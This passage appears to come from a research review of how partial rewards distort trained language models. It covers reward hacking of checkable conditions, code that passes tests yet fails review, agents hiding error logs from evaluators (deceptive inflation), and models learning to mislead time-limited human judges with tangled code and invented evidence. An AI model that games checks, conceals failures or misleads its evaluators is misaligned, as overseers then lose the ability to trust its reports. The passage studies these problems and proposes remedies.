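| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness improved calibration on HotpotQA and worsened it on the other questions. Both results make sense if the trained model reported nearly 100 percent confidence in every answer. A model that always reports 100 percent confidence has a calibration error equal to its failure rate, which here would be 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other questions, exactly the figures in the table. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement on HotpotQA therefore seems to have come from more correct answers, not from better estimates of which answers might be wrong.

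The rise from 0.40 to 0.46 is less certain than it looks because the researchers measured the two models' confidence differently. They asked the original model for an answer and a confidence together, but asked the correctness-only model for its confidence after it had answered. When they told the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty first, its error on the other questions fell to 0.39, about the same as before training.

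The comparison between the two trained copies is stronger evidence. Even without that analysis, the copy with the Brier reward had an error of 0.26 on the other questions. The correctness-only reward therefore left calibration well below what the same model could achieve with about one percentage point less accuracy on HotpotQA. This shows under-investment in calibration, whether or not training also degraded it.

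### Answers to questions that have none

If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my tablets" and doesn't name them, a good assistant asks which tablets they are. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied a mathematical version of this. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on questions with missing or contradictory information. The rate at which the models responded that they didn't know fell for all four, in some cases by more than 80 percent.

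Rewarding only correct answers can make refusals less likely, whereas it simply ignores stated confidence, which Damani's correctness-only model never had to give during training. Every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned 0. Whenever the model's other attempts were sometimes right, refusing scored below average, so by the covariance rule from earlier, training made it less likely.

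Song and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those. After ordinary training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at most 1 percent of the questions in each of three unanswerable test sets. With the new mixture, it refused 70 to 79 percent. One set contained factual questions, so the effect extended beyond mathematics. The smallest model hardly changed on unanswerable mathematics questions, refusing at most 4 percent.

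The new mixture usually lowered accuracy on answerable questions by a few percentage points. The largest drops, 3 to 10 points, were on a set of only 40 contest problems. The experiment changed both the questions and the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But the two are hard to separate, because a reward for justified refusals has no effect unless some training questions warrant refusal.

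### Passing the check without doing the task

A program can easily check some instructions, for example by counting the words in a reply or confirming that it contains no commas. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for an explanation that also had to contain exactly five numbers. When the researchers left out the number requirement, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation, which three judges scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the requirement included, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and the judges scored it 2.00. The reply still passed the check, correctly, because it contained five numbers.

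To find out whether training encourages such replies, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 requests, each with one to five checkable conditions. They rewarded one version of each model only for the share of conditions it met. The other version's reward, called CALIF, also included a small bonus when the reply was about as likely under the starting model, given the request without its conditions, as that model's own replies.

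| Model | Conditions met (out of 100) | Quality of the reply (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Conditions only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Quality fell in all five configurations when only the conditions counted. A program can check these conditions almost perfectly, so this is about as clear a case of neglect as the published experiments offer. However, the quality scores come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

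A comparison by Yoon and colleagues suggests that models can meet new conditions without giving up much quality, even if the conditions make good replies harder to write. On requests where the original model failed the check and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with the conditions-only reward but by only 0.28 with CALIF. However, CALIF gained less than half as much on the conditions as the conditions-only reward did, and the ones it learned to meet may have been the easier ones.

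The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 models show the same pattern outside the laboratory comparison. In three pairs of published versions, the version from after this kind of training met more conditions but wrote worse replies than the version from before it. The developers trained the models on other tasks at the same time, so we can't tell from these pairs which task caused the decline.

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained two models with both program checks and a large reasoning model's judgement, and found that the models' general capabilities were unaffected. This doesn't contradict Yoon's finding, because the reasoning model could reward qualities that a program cannot check. General capabilities, such as solving problems, can also stay the same while replies to constrained requests get worse.

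### Average success and the range of answers

Training on mathematics might also affect how well a model follows instructions, which an answer key does not measure. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 reasoning models 420 maths problems with added conditions on length, wording or format. The best model met all the conditions on only 50.71 percent of the problems. Fu and colleagues report that training for reasoning often makes models worse at following instructions, especially when their answers grow longer. A ranking of 23 models is weak evidence for this by itself, since the models differ in many ways besides how they learned to reason.

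*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares two models before and after training on 7,500 maths problems with an answer key. After training, the models followed instructions better on average, but there were fewer requests on which they succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. The table gives the changes in percentage points on two sets of instructions.

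| Model | Test | Average success | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Both changes can happen together if a model's attempts at each request become more alike. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of success per attempt on each of two requests. In 32 attempts, it has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once on each. If training raises the chance per attempt to 30 percent on one request and lowers it to zero on the other, average success rises from 10 to 15 percent, but the model can complete only one of them. Wei and colleagues found a shift of this kind, with more requests on which all 32 attempts succeeded and more on which all 32 failed.

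On average, a person who asks once is better off with the trained model. Someone who can generate many answers and pick the best may prefer the original model. A developer who plans further training may also prefer it, because a model cannot learn from successes it never produces.

The reverse experiment shows how this can hinder later training. Wei and colleagues first trained a model only on checkable instructions, and it began to open its maths solutions with an answer instead of working step by step. On a hard maths contest, its chance of getting at least one right answer fell for every number of attempts they tried, from 4 to 32. After 20 steps of subsequent training on mathematics, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts had fallen from 33.6 to 1.6 percent. The model now failed every attempt on about half the problems and succeeded on every attempt on most of the rest.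 The training method relies on differences between attempts at the same problem, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

The model may have kept its mathematical ability. Its probabilities changed most in the first piece of text it wrote, and when Wei and colleagues changed that opening, its chance of finding a right answer changed too. They ran each training setting only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures, but the averages rose and the coverage fell in all four comparisons in the table.

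### Code that passes its tests

Working code can still be hard to read, badly documented or awkward to maintain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human review in two studies. Both used existing models and had no copies trained on different rewards for comparison. The studies can therefore show which qualities tests leave out, but not whether training on tests made those qualities worse.

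For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, and its code passed all of them in 38 percent of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge into the project, including the four that had passed every test. The table gives the share of patches with each kind of problem.

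| Problem | Passed the tests (4 patches) | Failed the tests (11 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other faults in code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the main function, patches that passed had roughly as many problems as patches that failed. Only four patches passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points, and small differences between the columns mean nothing. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch usable. This estimate is rough because the reviewers had not written the original code, and both projects have stricter standards than much other software.

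METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of these problems. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

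Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. The adjusted approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

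The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards
- damage to other parts of the program
- failure to solve the original problem

The tests don't measure code quality. The other two reasons concern whether the code works, which the tests were meant to check but mismeasured. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that developers often write them to confirm one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. This seemed rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found a valid patch that the tests had rejected for only 1 of 27 problems. A test suite is therefore a less exact measure than an answer key, which makes it harder to rule out scoring error as an explanation for bad code.

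The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults in code quality.

Test scores rose faster than approval rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, as one might expect if training on tests were steadily making code worse in other ways. But the uncertainty is large, and the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that led the field at their release. Code quality also improved in at least one case, accounting for most of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to METR. It may still be lower than it would have been if training had rewarded more than passing tests, but comparing finished models cannot show that.

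## What changes when the evaluator sees only part of the work?

The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR could read every line of code, but people who judge an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as web search to carry out multi-step tasks) often see only the result. They can't penalise an omission they can't detect, as in the earlier example of the missing drug-database warning.

### Hidden errors and a trusting reader

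Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled training on feedback from people with an incomplete view. The system goes through a sequence of states s, which has a true value G(s). The person sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and has a belief B(s | o) about how likely each sequence is, given what they saw. They value the observation at the average over the possibilities,

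V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

An evaluator comparing two observations, o and o′, prefers o with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[V(o) − V(o′)])), where V(o) is how much the evaluator values o. The larger β is, the more reliably the evaluator chooses the observation they value more.

Suppose the developers treat these choices as if the person had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that if each sequence always produces the same log and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the learned reward for a sequence depends only on how good its log looks. Training therefore maximises the average apparent value of the sequences rather than their average true value.

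In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. The agent can also use a command that hides error messages. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure, because the person dislikes hidden errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

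The table compares a trusting person, who thinks a silent log has a 50 percent chance of hiding a failure, with a suspicious one, who puts the chance at 90 percent. CUDA installs successfully 50 percent of the time in the first case and 10 percent of the time in the second.

| After installing the drivers | True value, trusting case | Apparent value, trusting case | True value, suspicious case | Apparent value, suspicious case |
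|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the trusting case, an agent that hides errors scores 11 when CUDA works and −5 when it doesn't, for an average of 3. But the person values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure, so the average appears to be 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors even though logging them is better. With these rewards, hiding errors looks better unless the person is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure.

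Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The trained policy looks better than the best policy and leads the person to overestimate its work by more on average, here by 1.5 points instead of 0. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

### Effort spent on being seen

In the suspicious case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, because installing CUDA will probably fail. But the person suspects that a log with no CUDA entry hides a failure, and values that log at −4.4. Training therefore favours trying to install CUDA and logging the likely error. This shows that the agent has hidden nothing, but it lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

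In *overjustification*, the trained policy reduces how much the person underestimates its work, but the work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who keeps the adviser better informed by spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that training causes at least one of these problems whenever no policy both looks best and is best. The gap between a policy's apparent and true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. A policy that looks better than another but is worse has a larger gap, so it must have a larger overestimate (deceptive inflation), a smaller underestimate (overjustification), or both.

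*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a minimum size for the person's error. If training loses true value compared with the best policy, the person must have overrated the trained policy relative to the best one by at least that amount. In the trusting case, the person overrates hiding by 1.5 points relative to the best policy, and the loss is 0.5 points.

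In another example, training can lead an agent to skip work because the evaluator can't see whether it was done. The agent has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. The ordinary log records failures but not successes. If the NumPy installation works half the time, trying it gives an average value of 3, while stopping after Python gives 1. But an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a log with no mention of NumPy means it was installed will value that log at 5.5, so training favours stopping after Python. If the evaluator is only 10 percent sure, training favours trying the installation and producing a long log that proves when it worked. The evaluator dislikes reading long logs, so the true value is 2.5 instead of 3.

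All of these results depend on the evaluator having beliefs that don't match the agent's behaviour. If the person with the CUDA log knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors, they would treat silence as failure, and the apparent average would fall to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true value always disappears if the person knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. They regard this as unrealistic, and training makes the policy harder to know because it keeps changing it.

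### Why more comparisons may not help

Developers could try to correct for the person's limited view. But even if they knew exactly what the person saw and believed, the comparisons might not reveal what the person wants.

When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Suppose the person thinks the two cases are equally likely. We can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from their choices, which is 10 points. Both kinds could be worth 10, but success with the ordinary command could also be worth 0 and success with the hiding command 20. A system that inferred the second pair of values would hide errors, because hiding them would seem to be worth 8 points on average, compared with −1.5 for logging them.

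A million more comparisons between logs would leave both interpretations open, because the two agree on the average value of each log. Lang and colleagues prove that the person's choices cannot rule out a change to the values if, under the person's beliefs, the change averages zero for every possible log. The developers need different evidence, such as a log that records which command the agent used.

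Sometimes no such change is possible. In the NumPy example, other logs show the value of enough individual states to work out the rest, so the comparisons identify what the person wants. Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, with two settings for each. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that correctly modelled the person's beliefs found it in three of the four settings, although the theory did not settle the outcome in one of those three, and they attributed that success to luck.

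*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes a related suggestion. If the person merely sees less than the system, developers can train the reward model only on what the person saw. This stops the reward model from linking approval to details the person didn't see, but it doesn't show how the person would have judged those details.

### Three minutes to check an answer

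People can also overlook parts of the work they are shown because they don't have time to check them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on reading and programming tasks.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators through a freelancing site and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The evaluators could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

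These evaluators tested the models but did not provide the training rewards. For reading, one reward model had learned from other people, who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another from the preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in a suite that averaged 34 tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

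| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators also became worse at judging answers overall. In programming, their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, although they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

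The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on writing tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of the students' tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58.3 percent, but the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the original model's program. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's more convincing.

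Wen and colleagues trained other copies on true correctness to check whether training alone had caused the rise in approval of wrong answers. These copies became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less, which is good evidence that the incomplete rewards caused most of the rise. Programming evaluators also became better calibrated, unlike Kirchner's contractors, who struggled with maths solutions from a model trained for correctness.

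The reading result needs more caution because it is unclear whether the model saw the passage. A summary of the training data lists the question and answer options, but not the passage, as the model's input. If that list is complete, the model had no text to check its answers against and little way to improve except by arguing better. But elsewhere Wen and colleagues describe the model as picking fragments from the passage. The programming result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only ten evaluators.

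An evaluator with plenty of time may still lack information because the consequences haven't happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) separates this from Lang's problem. A patient might read an answer carefully and approve of it, then find a week later that the advice didn't work. Seeing every step the assistant took would not have shown the patient that the advice would fail.

Li and colleagues studied agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-playing, search and online shopping tasks. They trained each agent alongside a monitor that read everything the agent did and reported deception, and a separate verifier checked those reports before penalising the agent. On the role-playing tasks, they report a 26.0 percent improvement in reducing deception over the strongest alternative. This suggests that hidden steps matter in practice, but the agent also faced a new penalty, so the gain doesn't measure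 the effect of the evaluator's wider view alone.

### Does coverage shrink as agents gain tools?

When an agent has more tools, there is more to check. Suppose the medical assistant can search a drug database, read a patient's record and calculate a dose. An evaluator might check whether it uses each tool correctly and whether it passes the right medicines from the record to the database.

Wang and Huang argue that these interactions will outrun any realistic effort to check them. They assume that an agent with T tools has at least

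N(T) ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

quality dimensions. The first term counts one dimension per tool. There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tools, and α is the fraction of pairs that interact in a way that matters.

Suppose half the pairs of tools interact, so α = 0.5, and the developers measure three dimensions for every tool. With 10 tools, there are at least 10 + 0.5 × 45 = 32.5 dimensions, and the developers measure 30, so coverage is at most about 92 percent. With 50 tools, there are at least 50 + 0.5 × 1,225 = 662.5 dimensions, and they measure 150, so coverage is at most about 23 percent.

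Wang and Huang's second proposition generalises this. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and each measured dimension has some minimum cost, coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows. They consider this slower growth in spending normal because each new tool takes about the same work to connect, but more work than the last to check against all the existing tools.

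The arithmetic is correct, but it gives every dimension equal weight. Suppose the 50 single-tool dimensions account for half of what the user cares about, and the 100 most important interactions account for nine-tenths of the rest. Measuring those 150 dimensions would cover only 23 percent of the dimensions but 95 percent of what the user cares about. An agent may also never use most of the possible pairs of tools together.

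The cost assumption is also doubtful, because the result of one check can depend on many interactions. A program that compares the assistant's final dose with a known correct dose can detect a mistake in the record, the database search, the calculation or the transfer of information between them. This is the single-score objection again, with the same limit. The assistant could send the patient's record to an outside website and still give the correct dose, and a check on the dose alone would miss the disclosure.

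### Lower coverage and greater distortion

Wang and Huang then claim that distortion grows as coverage falls, and that its severity increases without bound. They cite their first proposition as support, but it only compares a system's allocation of effort with the best one at a given level of coverage, and doesn't compare different levels.

We can test the claim by extending the earlier square-root example. Every dimension again has a true weight of 1, measured dimensions have a reward weight of 1, and total effort stays fixed. The table shows the share of the best attainable value that the system loses, using the same tool counts as before and with N(T) at its minimum.

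| Tools | Coverage | Value lost when λ = 0.8 | Value lost when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 2% | 4% |
| 20 | 52% | 16% | 28% |
| 50 | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| 100 | 12% | 25% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 89% |

If the reward alone drives the system (λ = 1), the share lost keeps rising as tools are added. But Wang and Huang assume that λ is below 1, so the system has partly internalised the true objective. At λ = 0.8, the loss rises to about a quarter and then shrinks. Each measured dimension gets 25 times as much effort as an unmeasured one. Together, the measured dimensions take 88 percent of the effort with 50 tools but only 23 percent with 1,000, because the unmeasured dimensions then far outnumber them. The system divides the rest evenly among the unmeasured dimensions, as the best allocation would.

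The absolute shortfall keeps growing in this example, but it approaches a limit. Other assumptions would give different results, and the table doesn't predict how a real agent with 1,000 tools would behave. But the example shows that falling coverage alone doesn't mean distortion will keep getting worse. The outcome also depends on how strongly the reward drives behaviour and how much the measured dimensions matter.

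### What tests of tool use have covered

Wang and Huang proposed an experiment but did not run it. They would give the same base model different numbers of tools and measure qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They expect these qualities to decline as the number of tools grows.

Such a decline could have other causes. A model with 50 tools has more instructions to read and more chances to choose the wrong tool, even if nobody has trained it on an incomplete reward. New tools can also improve an unmeasured quality, as when a calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes. To separate these effects from neglect, researchers would need to compare copies with and without this training at each tool count, and check whether the training does more damage when there are more tools.

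Direct tests of this kind are hard to find. Nadaf's software library multiplies its distortion score by log₂(2^T/(T + 1) + 1), where T is the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. With 10 tools, the multiplier is about 6.6, so any initial score above about 0.15 reaches the maximum. The formula is a heuristic that assumes the prediction is right, so a high score is not evidence for the prediction.

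*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests how often agents exploit weaknesses in the evaluation of tool-using tasks, and compares closely related models to study the effect of reinforcement learning. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), reports such a comparison on a tool-use benchmark, in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent. This comparison is about the effect of training, not the number of tools. The survey also warns against counting exploits together with under-investment in unmeasured qualities, since an agent can neglect a quality without exploiting any fault in the tests.

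## Which remedies reduce the distortion?

A developer who finds that training has made medical answers less accurate can change the reward, limit how strongly they optimize for it, or rely on good behavior the model already shows. Which remedy is suitable depends on whether the reward leaves accuracy out or measures it badly.

### Adding a criterion

The obvious remedy is to measure the neglected quality, as the Brier score did for stated confidence. The new measure also needs a sensible weight. In the earlier example based on Wang and Huang's model, four equally important qualities share 100 units of effort and the reward covers completeness and relevance, each with a weight of 1. With λ = 0.8, the true value is 16.6 out of a possible 20. The table shows what happens if the developers add accuracy to the reward.

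| Reward weight on accuracy | Share of effort on accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 17.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 18.4 |
| 3 | 77% | 16.2 |
| 10 | 97% | 12.5 |

A weight of 0.1 on accuracy barely helps. A weight of 3 is worse than leaving accuracy out, because accuracy then takes too much effort from the other three qualities. Brevity remains unmeasured and gets less than 2 percent of the effort in every row.

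### Testing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing and vague criteria in a rubric before training begins. In the RubricArmor method, a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, if a rubric about the capital of France checked only the city's name, an answer that places Paris in Asia would earn full marks. A verifier confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a judge that doesn't see the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious.

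The model that wrote the answer then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question favoured the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for RubricArmor and 74.0 percent for the strongest alternative. When a model only described possible faults, without writing a faulty answer, the figure was 71.7 percent. In one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

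They then trained three models on 2,000 general questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. They also tested the models on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. The table compares RubricArmor with ChasingTail, the strongest alternative, which refines criteria by comparing good answers with one another.

| Model | Quality | Before training | ChasingTail | RubricArmor |
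|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Completeness | 11.1 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Communication | 46.6 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Completeness | 13.6 | 16.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Communication | 52.7 | 51.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Completeness | 23.3 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Communication | 55.1 | 54.8 | 58.2 |

With ChasingTail, completeness rose and communication fell in all three models. This is the usual pattern of neglect, although the largest fall was only 1.5 points. With RubricArmor, both improved.

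RubricArmor needs several model calls for each question, but it makes them only once, before training. A more serious limitation is that the same language model writes the bad answers, judges them and repairs the rubric. If the model can't recognise a subtle medical error, the rubric will probably still miss that error after seven rounds. Every criterion also has equal weight, so a new criterion about a dangerous dose counts no more than one about layout.

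### Revising a rubric during training

Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric mainly for verifiers that give credit for missing content. The judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The answer gets the lowest of the three scores.

After each stage of training, MetaRubric raises the weights of groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average, within limits that keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. It also rewords unclear criteria. Each rewording must bring the judge's assessments closer to those of a reference panel without changing the original requirement, so this step can correct mismeasurement but can't add a missing requirement.

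Other parts of the reward do cover qualities that a rubric may omit. The rubric part of the reward is

min(rubric score, support for the answer's claims as a whole) × (1 + Q)/2,

where Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose two answers about ibuprofen make only well-supported claims. A rambling one with a rubric score of 0.9 and a Q of 0.2 earns 0.54, while a focused one with a rubric score of 0.8 and a Q of 0.9 earns 0.76.

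MetaRubric did better than ordinary training with a fixed rubric in all 21 of Fan and Yoon's comparisons. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-8B scored 4.2 before training, 7.2 after ordinary training and 10.3 with MetaRubric. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, and for Qwen3-4B a different training algorithm without MetaRubric scored slightly higher than MetaRubric (13.3 against 13.0).

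Freezing the criteria and weights lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. Every version kept the Q term, so the comparison doesn't show how much rewarding relevance and concision helped. Retraining the model with only the final rubric gave a score of 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary training with the original rubric. A developer therefore can't expect to run MetaRubric once and reuse the finished rubric.

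### Keeping workers uncertain

Employers sometimes hide how they will combine several measures, so that workers can't concentrate on the most profitable one. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates who don't know which part of a syllabus an exam will cover have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to find out when such secrecy works.

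In one model, a worker has two measured tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants the worker to balance the two tasks. Before the work starts, she commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, one of which puts more weight on the first task and the other on the second.

Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between mathematics and reading, and an hour of teaching adds 1.2 points to the mathematics score or 1 point to the reading score. If both scores count equally, the teacher earns most by teaching only mathematics. If a coin toss at the end of term decides which score counts, a teacher who cares only about average pay will still teach only mathematics, but one who dislikes risk will spread the hours to avoid ending up with nothing. If the teacher's satisfaction is the square root of the points earned, the best division is about 5.5 hours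 of mathematics and 4.5 of reading.

The employer has to pay workers more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if the worker has no private information, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance between the tasks enough. In other cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task, a random scheme can beat every transparent scheme they consider.

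The scheme balances tasks that the employer already measures. A coin toss between mathematics and reading gives the teacher no reason to teach art.

### Dropping criteria at random

Standard training raises a language model's average reward and has no built-in aversion to risk, so random rewards can't affect the model the way they affect the teacher. Yang and colleagues, a different team from RubricArmor's, still found some benefit from their method, Rubric Dropout. At each training step, it ignores a random fraction of the criteria for each question but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

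They show that dropout doesn't change which answers training favours on average. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let δ_k be how far an answer's result on that criterion is above its group's average. Before the algorithm rescales the rewards within a group, the answer's lead over the group has

average = (1 − f) × (lead under the full rubric)

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of w_k²δ_k²).

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 because of ten criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 5 on average. The standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and about 1.6 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal about a trick that satisfies one criterion than about a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown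 that it is the mechanism.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B. The late average covers steps 400 to 600, when the model trained on the full rubric was already getting worse.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
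| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped and 21.5 points when none were. Dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria made the late average slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what mattered.

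The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the first medical run of the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the late average from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same setting scored only 23.1. The science gains of 6 to 7 points in the larger model are harder to attribute to chance, although they come from single runs.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across six combinations of subject and model size. But the 2.8-point gain comes from one of two pairs of runs, and ordinary dropout did better in the other pair.

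Rubric Dropout can't directly protect a quality that no criterion mentions. If no criterion penalises false statements, no subset does either, so a false sentence about ibuprofen doesn't lower the reward at any step. Dropout might help indirectly if it slows the spread of a trick that also damages the unmentioned quality, such as padding an answer with headings. The experiment offers only limited evidence about this, because the stronger judge also graded answers against a rubric, though not the one used in training. In medicine, dropping half the criteria raised the share of criteria met at step 600 from 31.3 to 44.0 percent for awareness of context, but only from 35.4 to 35.9 percent for communication.

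### Stopping early

In medicine, the peak scores in the table are almost the same with and without dropout. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak, around step 240, would have had a model about as good as any that dropout produced. Finding that peak requires a score that training doesn't use. Yang and colleagues graded answers every 20 steps with a judge that costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

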